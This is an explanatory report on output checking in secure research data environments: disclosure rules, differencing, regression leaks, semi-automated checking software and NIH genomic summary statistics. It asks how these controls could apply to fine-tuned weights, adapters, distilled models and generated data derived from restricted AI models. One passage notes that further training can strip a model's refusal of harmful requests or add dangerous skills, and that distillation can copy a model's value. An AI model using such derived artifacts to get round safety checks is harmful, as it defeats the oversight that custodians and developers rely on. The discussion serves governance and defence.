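# Output checking in secure data environments, and whether it could govern artifacts derived from restricted model weights

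## What output checking is, and what can be derived from restricted model weights

Output checking is the review of every file that a researcher wants to take out of a secure environment. The checkers ask whether the file could reveal something about a particular person or firm. A secure environment is a controlled computing facility where approved researchers analyse confidential data, such as tax returns, hospital records or genomes. Depending on the country and field, people also call it a research data centre, a data enclave, a trusted research environment, a secure data environment or a secure processing environment.

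Some AI developers also restrict access to their models' weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. They give the weights only to approved users or keep them in-house. People with access can still make new things from a model, such as a version retrained for medicine or a lower-cost imitation, and may want to take them elsewhere. How much of output checking, which data custodians have practised for some twenty years, could govern what people derive from such a model?

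### From approval to the airlock

Suppose an epidemiologist wants to know whether night-shift workers have more heart disease, and applies to Our Future Health, a British research programme that holds health information on volunteers. *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe* (2026) describes how the programme would vet her and her study. Staff check her credentials, her employer and the country she works in, and turn away researchers based in countries without data protection comparable to Britain's, such as China. She must show that she has been trained in data governance. She then submits her study to an independent board of experts, members of the public and volunteers, which approves only health research that serves the public good and fits the volunteers' consent. Approval lasts for a fixed period under a contract and covers only the data her study needs.

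The researcher logs in and works on records without names or addresses. She can analyse them but cannot take them out of the environment. When she wants to publish a table, she sends it to the airlock, where files wait for review. A staff member opens the file, compares it with the study's aims, checks that it contains findings and not the data themselves, and then releases it or sends it back.

The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) gives more detail on this last step at OpenSAFELY, another British platform for research on health records. The researcher first checks her own files, then explains on a form what each one shows and what protection she has already applied. Two checkers grade every file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected, and a file leaves only when both approve it. The checkers have passed an exam in output checking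 and, like the researcher, do not see the raw data. Most checks take less than half an hour, and most requests get through in under seven days.

Checkers worry, for example, that someone who reads a table of earnings for a small village might work out the income of its best-paid resident, even if the table doesn't list that income (Ritchie and Springbett, *Checking research outputs for confidentiality risks*). *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023), a manual for checkers and researchers, gives the example of a village of 16 people with mean earnings of £49,125. The researcher drops the highest earner as an outlier and reports a mean of £32,400 for the other 15. Either figure looks harmless alone. But the 16 villagers earned £786,000 in total and the 15 earned £486,000, so the highest earner made £300,000. Checkers call this differencing. Statistical disclosure control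 is the wider set of rules and methods for judging and lowering such risks, including minimum counts behind a figure and tests for totals that one contributor dominates.

### The Five Safes

The epidemiologist has passed through five kinds of control. Bailie and Gong (2025), in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, trace the framework that names them to 2003, when Britain's Office for National Statistics needed a way to let researchers use its detailed records. The Five Safes website puts the controls as questions, in roughly these words:

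- Projects: is this use of the data appropriate, lawful, ethical and sensible?
- People: can the users be trusted with the data?
- Data: do the data themselves carry a risk of disclosure?
- Settings: does the facility limit unauthorised use and mistakes?
- Outputs: are the results free of disclosures?

A custodian does not have to score well on all five. The Five Safes guidance on using the framework compares a public file with a secure environment. Anyone may download the public file for any purpose, so all the protection has to be in the data, and the custodian removes detail until nobody is recognisable. In a secure environment, strict controls on projects, people and settings, together with strict output checking, let the custodian leave the data very detailed.

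Critics of the framework object that one weak control can make the arrangement unsafe, and that nobody has said how to combine the five controls into an overall assessment. Bailie and Gong report both complaints and acknowledge that the framework contains no quantitative measure. They defend it as a set of principles for reasoning about a release, which seems fair, but it gives a custodian little help in deciding a hard case.

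Outputs come last in the list because once information is public, the custodian cannot supervise its use and no one can recall the copies. Bailie and Gong distinguish this flow of information, from the secure environment to the general public, from the flow from the custodian to approved researchers, during which the custodian can still close an account or end a project. HDR UK's *SAFE Outputs*, guidance from the national health data institute, advises custodians to assume that anything a researcher takes out could eventually become public, even if she has no plan to publish it. SATRE's *Data management*, part of a British specification for secure environments, accordingly makes disclosure control mandatory for every output. Its companion page, *Output Management*, adds a requirement to record what left, when, and under whose authority.

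For ordinary statistics, the danger at this last step is small. Ritchie calls research statistics generally very low risk, because a good statistic describes many people and so tends to reveal little about any one of them. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024), a guide for data services, reports little evidence to date that a breach through research outputs would do great harm. It reports good evidence that researchers make mistakes when they protect their own results, and that the public and data owners now expect a check. It suggests that a service with very few resources may check a random sample of files, or remove detail from the data instead. These conclusions rest more on experience and expert judgement, including a retreat of 20 practitioners from 15 organisations, than on any count of breaches.

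Output checking is also narrow in scope. Green and colleagues advise checkers to look for disclosure risk and leave the quality of the statistics to the researcher. They also advise against checking whether a result falls within the approved project, because they know of only two cases where it did not, both of them obvious. Our Future Health's reviewers do check this.

Checkers assume that the researcher is honest, meaning that she has not falsified a table to smuggle data out or hidden anything in the file. Green and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable and well supported by evidence. Ritchie is more cautious. He argues that a checker probably could not detect deliberate fraud, so the vetting of researchers has to deal with it. He also thinks that a checker who refuses an output must justify the refusal. The checker should start by assuming that the output identifies nobody, then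 look for a specific and plausible chain of events that would prove the assumption wrong. Otherwise no output would ever be released, because someone can always invent another way the data might leak.

### What people can make from a model

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to calculate its output. If an estate agent predicts the price of a flat as £3,000 per square metre plus £40,000, those two numbers are the weights, and training is the procedure that finds them from past sales. A large language model has billions of weights, and anyone with the file that contains them and enough computing power can run the model without anyone's permission. Restricted weights are those the holder keeps to itself or gives only to approved users. The holder can also offer a query service, in which users send questions and receive answers but not the weights.

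A derived artifact is anything someone makes with a base model (the model they start from) that could leave the secure environment separately from that model. The four main kinds contain very different things.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new material. A hospital might fine-tune a general language model on 10,000 discharge letters until it writes letters in the hospital's style. The result is a complete new set of weights, as large as the original, in which many numbers have changed only slightly. Anyone who receives this file can run the fine-tuned model without the base model.

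With an adapter, the hospital leaves the original numbers unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. In a common design, the adapter adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, to a square table of the base model's weights, W, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. The hospital could email a file that small, but the recipient could not use it without the base model.

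Distillation trains one model to imitate another. For example, an engineer could put 50,000 questions about tax law to a large model, collect the answers, and train a much smaller model to produce similar ones. The smaller model would acquire some of the large model's behaviour, though it might contain none of its weights. The engineer would need only the answers, so a query service would be enough.

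Generated data is whatever a model produces, such as text, records, images or predicted structures of molecules. A researcher might ask a model for 1,000 invented patient records to test some software, and export them as a spreadsheet. Of the four kinds of artifact, generated data looks most like the files that output checkers already handle. It is also the training data for distillation, so someone could use a harmless-looking file of answers to train a distilled model elsewhere.

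### What a check might have to protect

One concern with model weights, as with the village table, is the privacy of the people in the data. Bailie and Gong class the weights of a neural network with the coefficient of a regression, as aggregate information drawn from many individuals, but an aggregate can still reveal information about individuals. Green and colleagues warn that a machine learning model may contain records of the people it was trained on, or allow someone to work them out. For the hospital's letter-writing model, the people at risk are the patients in the 10,000 letters and anyone whose details were in the base model's training data.

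Membership inference is an attack in which someone uses a result or a model to guess whether a given record was in the data used to produce it. The guess can do harm even when the attacker learns nothing else. For example, if a model was trained only on the records of patients at an HIV clinic, an attacker who learns that a man's record was in the training data also learns his diagnosis.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a custodian releases. A randomised procedure M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results, P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S). At ε = 0.1, including one person's record can make any result at most about 11 percent more likely.

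Such a guarantee protects only the people in the data, not the weights themselves, which the holder may want to protect for commercial reasons or because it has promised to control who uses the model. The four kinds of artifact differ in how much of the base model they give away. Releasing fine-tuned weights is, for most purposes, releasing the base model. An adapter gives away very little of it, while a distilled model can give away much of its value without copying any of its weights. A reviewer would also have trouble judging how much an artifact gives away by opening the file. Model weights are usually both binary files and very large numeric files, which SATRE lists as outputs that people may be unable to check by hand. SATRE accepts refusing to release any such files as a valid policy.

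A reviewer would also need a capability test, which measures what a derived model can do and, in particular, whether it can help cause serious harm. Unlike a table of earnings, a derived model might help someone write malicious software or alter a virus. Further training might add such a skill or remove the base model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Output checkers are not trained to test for this. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) comes closest to combining output checking with capability testing. It suggests that secure environments for hazardous biological data could add a biosecurity screen to their output checks, to stop dangerous sequences, usable protocols and advice on optimisation from leaving. This would extend output checking well beyond what it does now.

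Output checking was designed to protect the people in the data, originally in statistics about them. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes it as established practice for statistical results and as recent for trained models. Its assumption that researchers are honest may be harder to carry over to restricted weights than any particular rule. That assumption works where the main danger is a researcher carelessly releasing a table that reveals personal information. But developers often restrict weights because they fear that users would deliberately copy or misuse them, and checkers leave it to the vetting stage to exclude such users.

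Nine cases give evidence on how much of output checking could carry over to restricted models. Five concern data enclaves and the law around them: tables and regressions leaving a national statistics service, genomic data at the US National Institutes of Health, UK Biobank before and after its data exposure in 2026, trained models leaving British research environments, and the European rules on when a released model counts as anonymous. The other four concern restricted models: LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to approved researchers in 2023; AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structures of biological molecules; the review of distilled models and generated data; and the testing of derived weights for dangerous capabilities before release.

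## Tables and regressions leaving a national statistics service

The Secure Research Service at the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), one of the largest secure environments in Britain, gives approved researchers access to de-identified records on earnings, businesses, schooling and other subjects. According to *Office for National Statistics (ONS)*, a report from ADR UK, a partnership that supports research on government records, the service has over 6,000 accredited researchers and 142 datasets. About 1,900 of those researchers are working on some 800 projects at any given time. Output checking is most settled for tables and regressions, so they are a good place to see what each test assumes before anyone applies it to a model.

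### One request, from form to release

Suppose an economist uses the service to study whether exclusion from school lowers pupils' later earnings, and she wants to publish a table and a regression. She first applies the disclosure rules herself. These vary by dataset, and a spreadsheet kept inside the service lists each dataset's threshold and any special rules (ONS, 2022).

She then fills in a request form and names the datasets behind each file. An older ONS guide also requires the unweighted counts. If each respondent in a survey stands for 2,000 people, a figure of 12,000 comes from six respondents, and the checkers need to see that unweighted count.

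Two members of staff independently review every file by hand, according to DARE UK's *SOAR*, which describes a pilot that DARE UK funded at the service. They compare the counts with the threshold and look for the other problems described below. They also open graph files to make sure they contain no underlying data, a step that appears in the Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026), which covers research on English pupils. According to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024), staff also check whether each file fits the project's aims, which Green and colleagues advise services not to do.

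The checkers can release the file, release part of it or refuse it. If they withhold any of it, they send the researcher a report explaining why, as DARE UK's *SACRO* (2024) describes, and she changes the output or reworks the analysis.

In early 2022 the ONS told researchers to expect output checks to take five working days, and it restarted the count whenever a researcher answered a query. By November 2023 it was asking them to allow at least ten days and put the recent average closer to 15. SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023), which came out of a project to automate part of the work, attributes such delays to the volume of requests, since checking one output should take only minutes.

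Until 2024 the service also released some outputs with restrictions. A researcher with "pre-publication clearance" could share an output only with named members of the project and whoever had commissioned it, and had to destroy the output when the project ended. Publication clearance had stricter requirements but let her distribute the output freely. In June 2024 the ONS replaced its three levels of clearance with one, which lets researchers keep an output indefinitely and share it within the terms of their project. ADR UK attributes the change to the growing number and complexity of requests and doesn't mention any leak.

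The older arrangement is closer to what the developer of a restricted model might want, since it could let a fine-tuned model go to a second approved laboratory but not to the public. But it works only if the recipient keeps her promise after the file leaves the service.

### Small counts

By default, the service does not release a count of people below ten. Here is an invented table of pupils in one district:

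| | Not excluded | Excluded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 212 | 31 | 243 |
| Girls | 238 | 4 | 242 |
| Total | 450 | 35 | 485 |

The cell with four girls fails the output check. Neighbours may well know who some of them are, and if the economist then split them by family income or health, she could reveal something new about each girl.

If a researcher blanks only the cell for the four excluded girls, a reader can recover it by subtracting the 238 girls in the remaining cells from the total of 242. The Department for Education therefore makes researchers recalculate the totals from the cells that remain. The total for girls becomes 238, the total for excluded pupils 31 and the grand total 481. For children in need, whose records come from social services, the researcher may also have to blank the next smallest cell. Even with recalculated totals, a reader who finds the true total of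 485 in another publication can subtract 481 and recover the four.

The department says it uses a minimum of ten because the number is high enough to protect a range of datasets and easy for staff to check against. *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, a paper on how services choose their thresholds, describes a simple analysis that ONS staff ran on randomly generated data in the early 2000s. The analysis, now lost, suggested that opportunities for differencing fall very rapidly once the minimum rises above five or six, so ten looked very safe, and it was acceptable to researchers. The paper attributes the popularity of ten to its being a memorable round number that other people already use.

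A minimum of three has a firmer basis, because if a total covers only two firms, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's exactly. Services differ in the rules they set above that minimum. OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* (2023) raised the threshold for suppressing small numbers to seven and added a rounding requirement. Within the ONS service, researchers using higher education data round every count to the nearest five, and those using records on children in need suppress figures from one to five.

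The threshold of ten is therefore a convention with a safety margin, and it was not set by measuring where harm begins. A reviewer of derived models would also want a simple number to check against, but would have even less evidence for choosing one.

A cell that passes the threshold can still reveal information about individuals. If all 14 pupils of one ethnic group in a district had been excluded, anyone who knew a pupil in that group would learn of that pupil's exclusion. Checkers call this class disclosure. The department treats full and empty cells as high risk and in most cases has researchers suppress them, unless both checkers agree that the figure was almost inevitable (no five-year-olds sat A-levels, for example). This is in tension with its general rule that counts of zero are allowed.

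Reporting the highest salary in a dataset is a disclosure risk at any sample size, since that salary usually belongs to one person. The department therefore requires at least ten people to share a reported maximum or minimum. Large counts also protect people less when each record holds very many measurements, as a genome does.

### Dominant firms

Suppose 12 firms make a certain chemical, and a researcher wants to publish their combined turnover of £1,000 million. Twelve firms are enough to pass the threshold. But the largest firm accounts for £800 million, the second for £150 million, and the other ten share the remaining £50 million. The second firm can subtract its own £150 million and conclude that the largest firm's turnover is at most £850 million, which is only 6.25 percent above the true figure.

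Under a 10 percent rule, the combined total for the firms outside the top two must be at least 10 percent of the largest firm's figure, so that the second-largest firm cannot estimate that figure too closely. This cell fails because those firms total only £50 million, below the required £80 million.

The checking software described in *SACRO* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2023) includes this rule, with 10 percent as the default. The paper describes the rule as leaving out the three largest firms instead of two, which is stricter, but the cell fails either way. The cell also fails the software's second dominance test, which requires the two largest firms to contribute less than 90 percent of the total, because its two largest contribute 95 percent.

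Checkers told the SACRO project that they rarely have trouble with dominance. It mostly affects business data, and researchers tend to deal with it before they finish the analysis, because one very large firm distorts the statistics anyway.

The rule is relevant to restricted models because it protects a commercial secret, a firm's turnover, and the likely attacker is a competitor. Output checking therefore already covers more than personal privacy. But the rule protects a firm that the data describe, rather than the organisation that holds the data. A developer may well worry that someone will rebuild its model from the model's answers, whereas the ONS has no need to stop a researcher from rebuilding its database from published tables.

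### Differencing

One release gives mean pay of £31,200 for a department's 25 staff, and another gives mean pay of £30,000 for 24 of them. Subtracting the totals, as in the village example, reveals that the remaining person is paid £60,000 (£780,000 minus £720,000), although both groups are well above the minimum of ten.

Rounding the counts only partly protects the director. If both releases rounded to the nearest five, each would report 25 people. Someone who knew that the second group left out only the director could try every possible pair of group sizes, from 24 and 23 up to 27 and 26, and still place his pay between £58,800 and £62,400. Rounding does hide the one-person difference between the groups, which protects him from readers who don't already know about it.

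A checker can catch this by comparing the files if both averages are in a single request, but they might come from different researchers in different years. Smith and colleagues left differencing out of the first version of their software because services often have no clear or complete rules for it, and because a later check would require someone to find the other outputs and get much more information from the researcher. As of July 2023, the software still had no such check. Smith and colleagues were looking into ways to flag the risk within one work session, and a library of past outputs that might allow a partial check across sessions.

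### When a regression is really a table

A regression estimates how an outcome, such as earnings, varies with other characteristics. With a single characteristic x and an outcome y, the slope is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages and the sums run over everyone in the sample. Each person adds a little to both sums, and countless different samples would produce the same b. To work back to one person's earnings, an attacker would need to know nearly everything about everyone else. This is why most regression coefficients are low risk.

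The argument depends on the regression having many more people than coefficients. With two people and two coefficients, the line passes through both points, so anyone who knows a person's x can calculate that person's earnings. Statisticians measure the margin by the degrees of freedom, the number of observations minus the number of estimated coefficients. The economist's regression might have 500 people and six coefficients, which gives 494 degrees of freedom. The Department for Education requires more than ten degrees of freedom. It also requires successive regressions to differ by at least ten observations, which guards against differencing.

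A regression can pass this test and still reveal someone's pay. Take the 25 staff again, and let the only characteristic be whether someone is the director:

pay = a + b × director

The last term is zero for the other 24 people, so a is their mean pay, £30,000. The coefficient b is the difference between the director's salary and that mean, also £30,000, so a + b is the director's salary, £60,000. With 25 observations and two coefficients, the regression has 23 degrees of freedom, well above ten, but it contains the same information as a table of mean pay in which one cell contains a single person.

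A regression reproduces a table of averages when all the characteristics are categories and it has a coefficient for every combination of them. Adding other variables doesn't protect a person who is alone in a category, because an ordinary regression fits that person's outcome exactly. The department therefore tells checkers to query any regression that uses only categories or has one observation in a category. It also discourages plots of residuals (the gaps between actual and predicted values) because each point usually represents one person.

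A hospital that fine-tunes a language model on 10,000 letters may adjust billions of weights, far more than it has letters, whereas the economist's regression has far fewer coefficients than records. The reasoning that makes a regression safe therefore doesn't apply to the model, even though both files are lists of estimated numbers. This doesn't prove that the model reveals what was in the letters.

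### Rules, principles and statbarns

In rules-based checking, a fixed rule determines whether an output is released. *Quantitative Data*, a guide for output checkers, gives the example of requiring at least five observations for any frequency. Such rules keep decisions consistent over time and between teams, and producers of official statistics generally use them. Research environments are more likely to use principles-based checking, in which a checker starts from the rule but can depart from it after looking at the context.

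Checkers have more reason to want that freedom when they review research, because official statisticians publish much the same tables every year while researchers keep inventing new ones. A rigid minimum count of ten would stop a researcher from writing that she compared five academies with five other state schools, although anyone can count the schools in a district. The department accepts counts of three or more for types of school. Checkers also need judgement to block outputs that pass every numerical test but should not leave, as with the director's pay.

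The ONS service uses principles-based checking, but the checker doesn't decide exceptions alone. A researcher who wants to release a count below ten from pupil data has to explain to the department why the number is essential to her research and show that it identifies nobody, even when combined with statistics that are already public. The ONS applies the policy, and the data owner decides on the exception. ONS (2022) announced a new request form on which researchers must justify exceptions more fully, but the rules didn't change. In the SACRO workshops, services reported exceptions either in most weeks or every few weeks, usually over small numbers or differencing.

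This division of labour could carry over to restricted weights fairly easily. A developer would first have to define a routine file and say how much risk it accepts. Staff at the secure environment would then apply that standard to routine files and send hard cases back to the developer.

The US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, secure rooms that the Census Bureau runs with universities and other partners, rely more on fixed rules. For Census data, researchers round counts and estimates under a set scheme before the bureau's staff will clear them, and a review board handles unusual cases.

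DataSHIELD, software for analysing data held at several institutions without moving the records, automates checking the most. A researcher sends a command, the server at each institution computes the result, and the software returns it only if it falls within limits set by the custodian, such as a minimum number of people in a cell. Nobody reviews the result. Smith, Albashir and colleagues, in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, call this a strict rules-based approach. Of the systems here, DataSHIELD is the most like a query service for a restricted model, where automatic filters can also refuse a request. Both are quick, but they share a weakness, because a limit that applies to each request separately would let through both of the pay averages in the differencing example.

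No service can write a separate rule for every statistic a researcher might want, so the SACRO project groups statistics with the same disclosure risks into classes it calls statbarns. A pie chart and a frequency table belong to the same class because both show how many people fall into each group. A histogram is also a set of counts, so a checker can treat a bar at one end with few people in it as a small cell and apply the same minimum count. The checker identifies the output's class instead of looking up rules for histograms. For each class, Ritchie's guide gives an example, the main risks, the reasons for any rule and advice on judging an exception.

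Statbarns depend on experts already understanding how a class of output can leak information. Fine-tuned weights would need their own class, and the reasons for its rules would have to cover any secrets or dangerous abilities in the weights, as well as the people in the training data.

### Checks that run with the analysis

SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) also produced software that applies these tests while the researcher works. She types "acro" before her usual Python, R or Stata command, and the software runs the analysis, tests the result, and shows her the result and the outcome of the tests. In a demonstration with an open dataset of nursery applications, Smith, Preen and colleagues requested a table, and the software returned it with a notice that four cells might need suppressing because they fell below the threshold.

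By default the software flags such cells without blanking them, though the researcher can switch on suppression. She can also redesign the table, delete it from her list of outputs, add a comment or request an exception. When she finishes, the software saves the results and test reports in a package for the checkers. She can include results from commands the software doesn't support, but a person has to check those without its help.

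The checkers open the package in a viewer that highlights the problem cells and shows a recommendation along with the researcher's comments. To override the recommendation, they must write down why. Staff can edit the service's limits in a separate settings file. The defaults require at least ten people in a cell and at least ten degrees of freedom, and include the two dominance tests. The project also built tools that attack trained machine learning models to see what the models leak.

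Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs*, stress that the software assists checkers and does not replace them. It also warns researchers about problems earlier. A researcher who sees the warning while the table is still on her screen can fix it in a minute, whereas one who hears about it from a checker two weeks later has to go back to the data and rejoin the queue. Earlier warnings could also be useful for fine-tuning, where a hospital would rather learn of a problem before paying for the training run.

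### How well the checks work

The evidence that the software finds the problems it should is thin. Smith, Albashir and colleagues include a case study from the Grampian Data Safe Haven, a secure environment in Scotland. Staff there ran the software on code and files from past projects that human checkers had reviewed, and concluded that it was as accurate as a human checker. The case study doesn't give the number of files tested, problems in those files, missed problems or false alarms. If the earlier human decisions served as the benchmark, a risk that both the checker and the software overlooked would have counted as agreement.

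Much of the other feedback on the viewer came from live demonstrations, because installing new software inside a secure environment is slow. Grampian had to work around restrictions on Python and asked for support for more of the statistical methods researchers use in R.

The ONS has since tried the tools itself in SOAR, a 14-month pilot with £46,760 of funding that set out to compare the software with manual checking in the Secure Research Service. DARE UK's *SOAR making research output checking faster and safer* reports that, in the first few months after the March 2025 launch, the team got the Python version and the viewer working inside the service, ran into compatibility problems with the Stata and R versions, and recruited three outside organisations to test the tools. DARE UK's later summary says the pilot gave valuable insights into how effectively the software identifies risks, but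 it gives no detection rate, false alarm count or time saved.

There also seems to be no published study of how often human checkers disagree with one another or miss a disclosive result. A guide commissioned by the Administrative Data Research Network (ADRN) refers to many years of experience "with very few problems" and concludes that the risk is negligible. That record is some evidence of low risk, given how many results such services have released. But a person who works out a colleague's salary from two published averages has no reason to report it, so a lack of known breaches can't show how many disclosive results got through. It is equally consistent with careful checking and with Ritchie's view that research statistics are seldom dangerous to begin with.

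Practice appears to vary. Green and Ritchie (2024), in *Output checking retreat*, report that staff from British services held differing views on best practice. One participant had learned the job as a process that had always been done that way, and realised only at the retreat how much of it checkers could change.

These gaps matter little for tables, but they would matter more if someone proposed two independent reviewers as a safeguard for model weights. Nobody has published how much the second reviewer adds, even for files that people can read.

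Services could measure how often checking goes wrong with modest effort. Under the SACRO statement, they should monitor the error rates of people and software, for example by recording incidents and how often the first checker stops an output. Where two people check every file, a service could also record both decisions before they confer and count the disagreements. To find the errors that both make, it would have to include test files with known problems without telling the checkers. The UK Data Service's *SOCRATES* project, a pilot of semi-automated checking at another large British secure environment, is due to finish in October 2026. The project team has promised evidence on whether the software can make checking more efficient without weakening security.

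## Genomic data at the US National Institutes of Health

In 2008, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, closed public access to summary statistics from its restricted collections of human genomes. It restored access to most of these statistics in 2018. In 2025, it decided that generative AI models trained on the genomes must, for now, stay with approved researchers.

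A researcher who wants genomic data from NIH applies for access, names the people who will use the data, and signs an agreement called the Data Use Certification. She may not pass the data, or anything NIH counts as a "data derivative", to anyone else without written approval, and she must destroy what she holds when the project closes. Staff at the ONS check each file before it leaves, whereas NIH relies mainly on the agreement, so its control over what researchers share depends heavily on what it counts as a derivative.

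### How thousands of safe counts can identify one person

Geneticists look for the causes of a disease by comparing people with and without it at hundreds of thousands of markers, which are places where human DNA commonly varies. A typical marker comes in two versions, A and B, and everyone has two copies, one from each parent. For every marker, a study can therefore publish the share of its participants' copies that are A.

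Geneticists and forensic scientists used to assume that nobody could pick out an individual from such pooled figures. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, tested the assumption. They started from a forensic problem, how to tell whether a suspect's DNA is present in a sample that mixes DNA from many people. Their method needs the person's own genotype, the frequency of A in the mixture, and the frequency of A in a reference population of similar ancestry. For each marker j, it calculates

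D_j = |Y_j − Pop_j| − |Y_j − M_j|

where Y is the share of the person's own copies that are A (0, 0.5 or 1), Pop is the frequency in the reference population and M is the frequency in the mixture. D is positive when she is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. If her DNA is not in the mixture, the values should average out at about zero. If it is, she has pulled M very slightly towards herself.

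The same calculation works on a study's published frequencies. Here is an invented study of 100 patients, with three markers:

| Marker | Her share of A (Y) | Reference population (Pop) | Study (M) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.70 − 0.66 = +0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.60 − 0.57 = +0.03 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.02 |

The differences add up to +0.05, which hints that she took part. To judge whether the hint means anything, Homer and colleagues divide the average difference by its margin of error:

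T = mean(D) / (SD(D) / √s)

SD(D) is the spread of the differences and s is the number of markers. In the example, T is about 0.9, which chance alone would often produce. But the margin of error shrinks as the number of markers grows. Suppose instead that the average difference is only 0.0003 and the spread is 0.011. T would be 0.05 with three markers, too small to count as evidence, but 6.1 with 50,000 independent markers, far more than chance could plausibly explain.

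Homer and colleagues tested this on real DNA by making eight kinds of mixture that included people whose genotypes they already had. They measured the mixtures on chips that read roughly half a million markers. In the simplest mixtures, one person supplied 90 or 99 percent of the DNA and a second person the rest. In the hardest, 184 people supplied 95 percent and another 41 or 47 people supplied the rest, about 0.1 percent each. The team reported detecting people who contributed less than 0.1 percent. A participant in a study of 1,000 people contributes 0.1 percent to its published frequencies, and a list of frequencies has none of the measurement noise of a physical mixture. The team concluded that publishing only frequencies or genotype counts does not hide who took part.

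An output checker who applied a minimum count of ten would find nothing wrong with the invented study. Its 100 patients have 200 copies of each marker, so a frequency of 0.34 means 68 copies, which at least 34 patients must carry. The other frequencies also pass, and the checker could review half a million of them without finding one to refuse. The attacker adds up the minute amount that each frequency reveals about everyone in the study. Unlike differencing, this doesn't require two results that differ by one person. The attack is a form of membership inference, so in a study of patients with one disease it also reveals a diagnosis.

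### How many markers are too many

Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, worked out how far the attack reaches. They found that an attacker's power depends mainly on the number of independent markers, m, divided by the number of people in the study, N. With a very large reference population, the attacker needs

m/N = (z_α + z_β)²

where z_α and z_β are the points on the normal curve that match the false alarm rate the attacker will accept and the detection rate the attacker wants. To detect 80 percent of participants while wrongly flagging 5 percent of outsiders, the sum is 1.64 + 0.84 and the ratio is about six. For a study of 1,000 people, this means 6,000 markers. To detect 99 percent while wrongly flagging one outsider in a million, the ratio is about 50.

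The stricter standard matters to an attacker who is searching without a particular person in mind. If the attacker holds the genotypes of a million people, 1,000 of whom were in the study, the test at the looser standard would flag 800 participants and about 50,000 outsiders, which is nearly useless. At the stricter standard it would flag 990 participants and about one outsider. But an attacker who is interested in one neighbour, and already thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she took part, would be 94 percent sure after a positive result at the looser standard.

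Large studies are harder to attack. People inherit neighbouring markers together, so the common markers in the genome amount to only about 50,000 independent ones, and publishing more of them adds little. A study of 1,000 people that publishes all of them has a ratio of 50 independent markers per participant. With 10,000 people the ratio is five, and in Visscher and Hill's simulations their test identified 71 percent of participants at the looser standard. By the same formula, the test would identify about 17 percent of participants in a study of 100,000 people.

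The attacker also needs good reference data. When Visscher and Hill simulated a study of 10,000 people with a reference group of 100, their test identified 8 percent of participants, barely above its false-positive rate. With a study of 1,000 and a reference group of 100, the original test wrongly identified non-participants as participants 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 6.5 percent for Visscher and Hill's test. That is a serious fault in a method meant for forensic use, but it doesn't make the published frequencies safe, because an attacker can use the better test.

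A data custodian could turn the ratio into a release rule by capping the number of markers at some multiple of the number of participants. The cap would have to cover everything ever published about the same people. Two files of 3,000 markers each, from the same 1,000 participants, have a ratio of three separately and six together if the markers are different. As with differencing, a checker who judges each file alone would miss this. The remedy is easier than for differencing, because the service only needs to keep a running total of markers for each group of participants, not search old tables for a dangerous pair. No cap would remove the risk entirely. Even at a ratio of one, an attacker who accepts 5 percent false alarms would detect about a quarter of participants.

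### Closing the summary results and reopening them

Visscher and Hill record that NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, restricted access to aggregate data because of the 2008 paper. NIH immediately removed the aggregate results of its genetic studies from open access, so researchers who wanted only the frequencies had to apply for them.

This hindered other scientists, because a journal article reports only the few markers relevant to its own question, while the complete set lets them study different questions. *GSR update FAQs*, from NHGRI, the genome research institute within NIH, lists some uses of the complete set: checking whether a result from another study holds up, finding how common a variant is in different populations, and judging whether a variant in a patient's genetic test is likely to cause disease.

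NIH asked for the public's views in 2017. Three American university associations agreed that summary results should be released through appropriate controlled access, according to AAU's *Associations Ask NIH to Clarify Policies on Genomic Data Sharing*. NIH nevertheless announced on November 1, 2018 that it would allow unrestricted access to the summary results of most studies it supports (University of Miami, *NIH Updates Management of Genomic Summary Results Under GDS Policy*, 2018). These results include the frequencies and the estimated effect of each marker on a disease, with its standard error and p-value.

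NIH's *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (2018) gives the agency's reasons. NIH had concluded that open access could greatly benefit research and clinical care at low risk to participants' privacy. It accepted that certain kinds of research could carry a small risk of someone learning about an individual, and it kept protections for studies with particular privacy concerns, such as those of geographically isolated populations or of people with rare or stigmatising traits. The institution that submits a study decides whether it is "sensitive". If it is, a researcher can get the summary results only by requesting the full dataset, according to UC Irvine's *An update to the NIH Policy for the Management of Genomics Summary* (2018). NIH's later *Responsible Use of Human Genomic Data Informational Resource* adds possible harm to a group as a reason to keep results controlled.

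Nobody had refuted the attack in the meantime. NIH decided that the remaining risk was worth taking, much as a principles-based output checker might allow a count of three schools. Its exceptions also depend on how much harm exposure would do, not on how easy it is statistically to expose someone. A study of 500 people with high blood pressure has a far higher ratio of markers to people than one of 100,000 people with a stigmatising illness, which makes its participants easier to expose, yet an institution could reasonably allow open access to the first and restrict the second. The policy makes sense if few people would bother to attack a blood pressure study, but it is less reassuring for a participant whose genotype someone else already has.

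### Models as derivatives of the data

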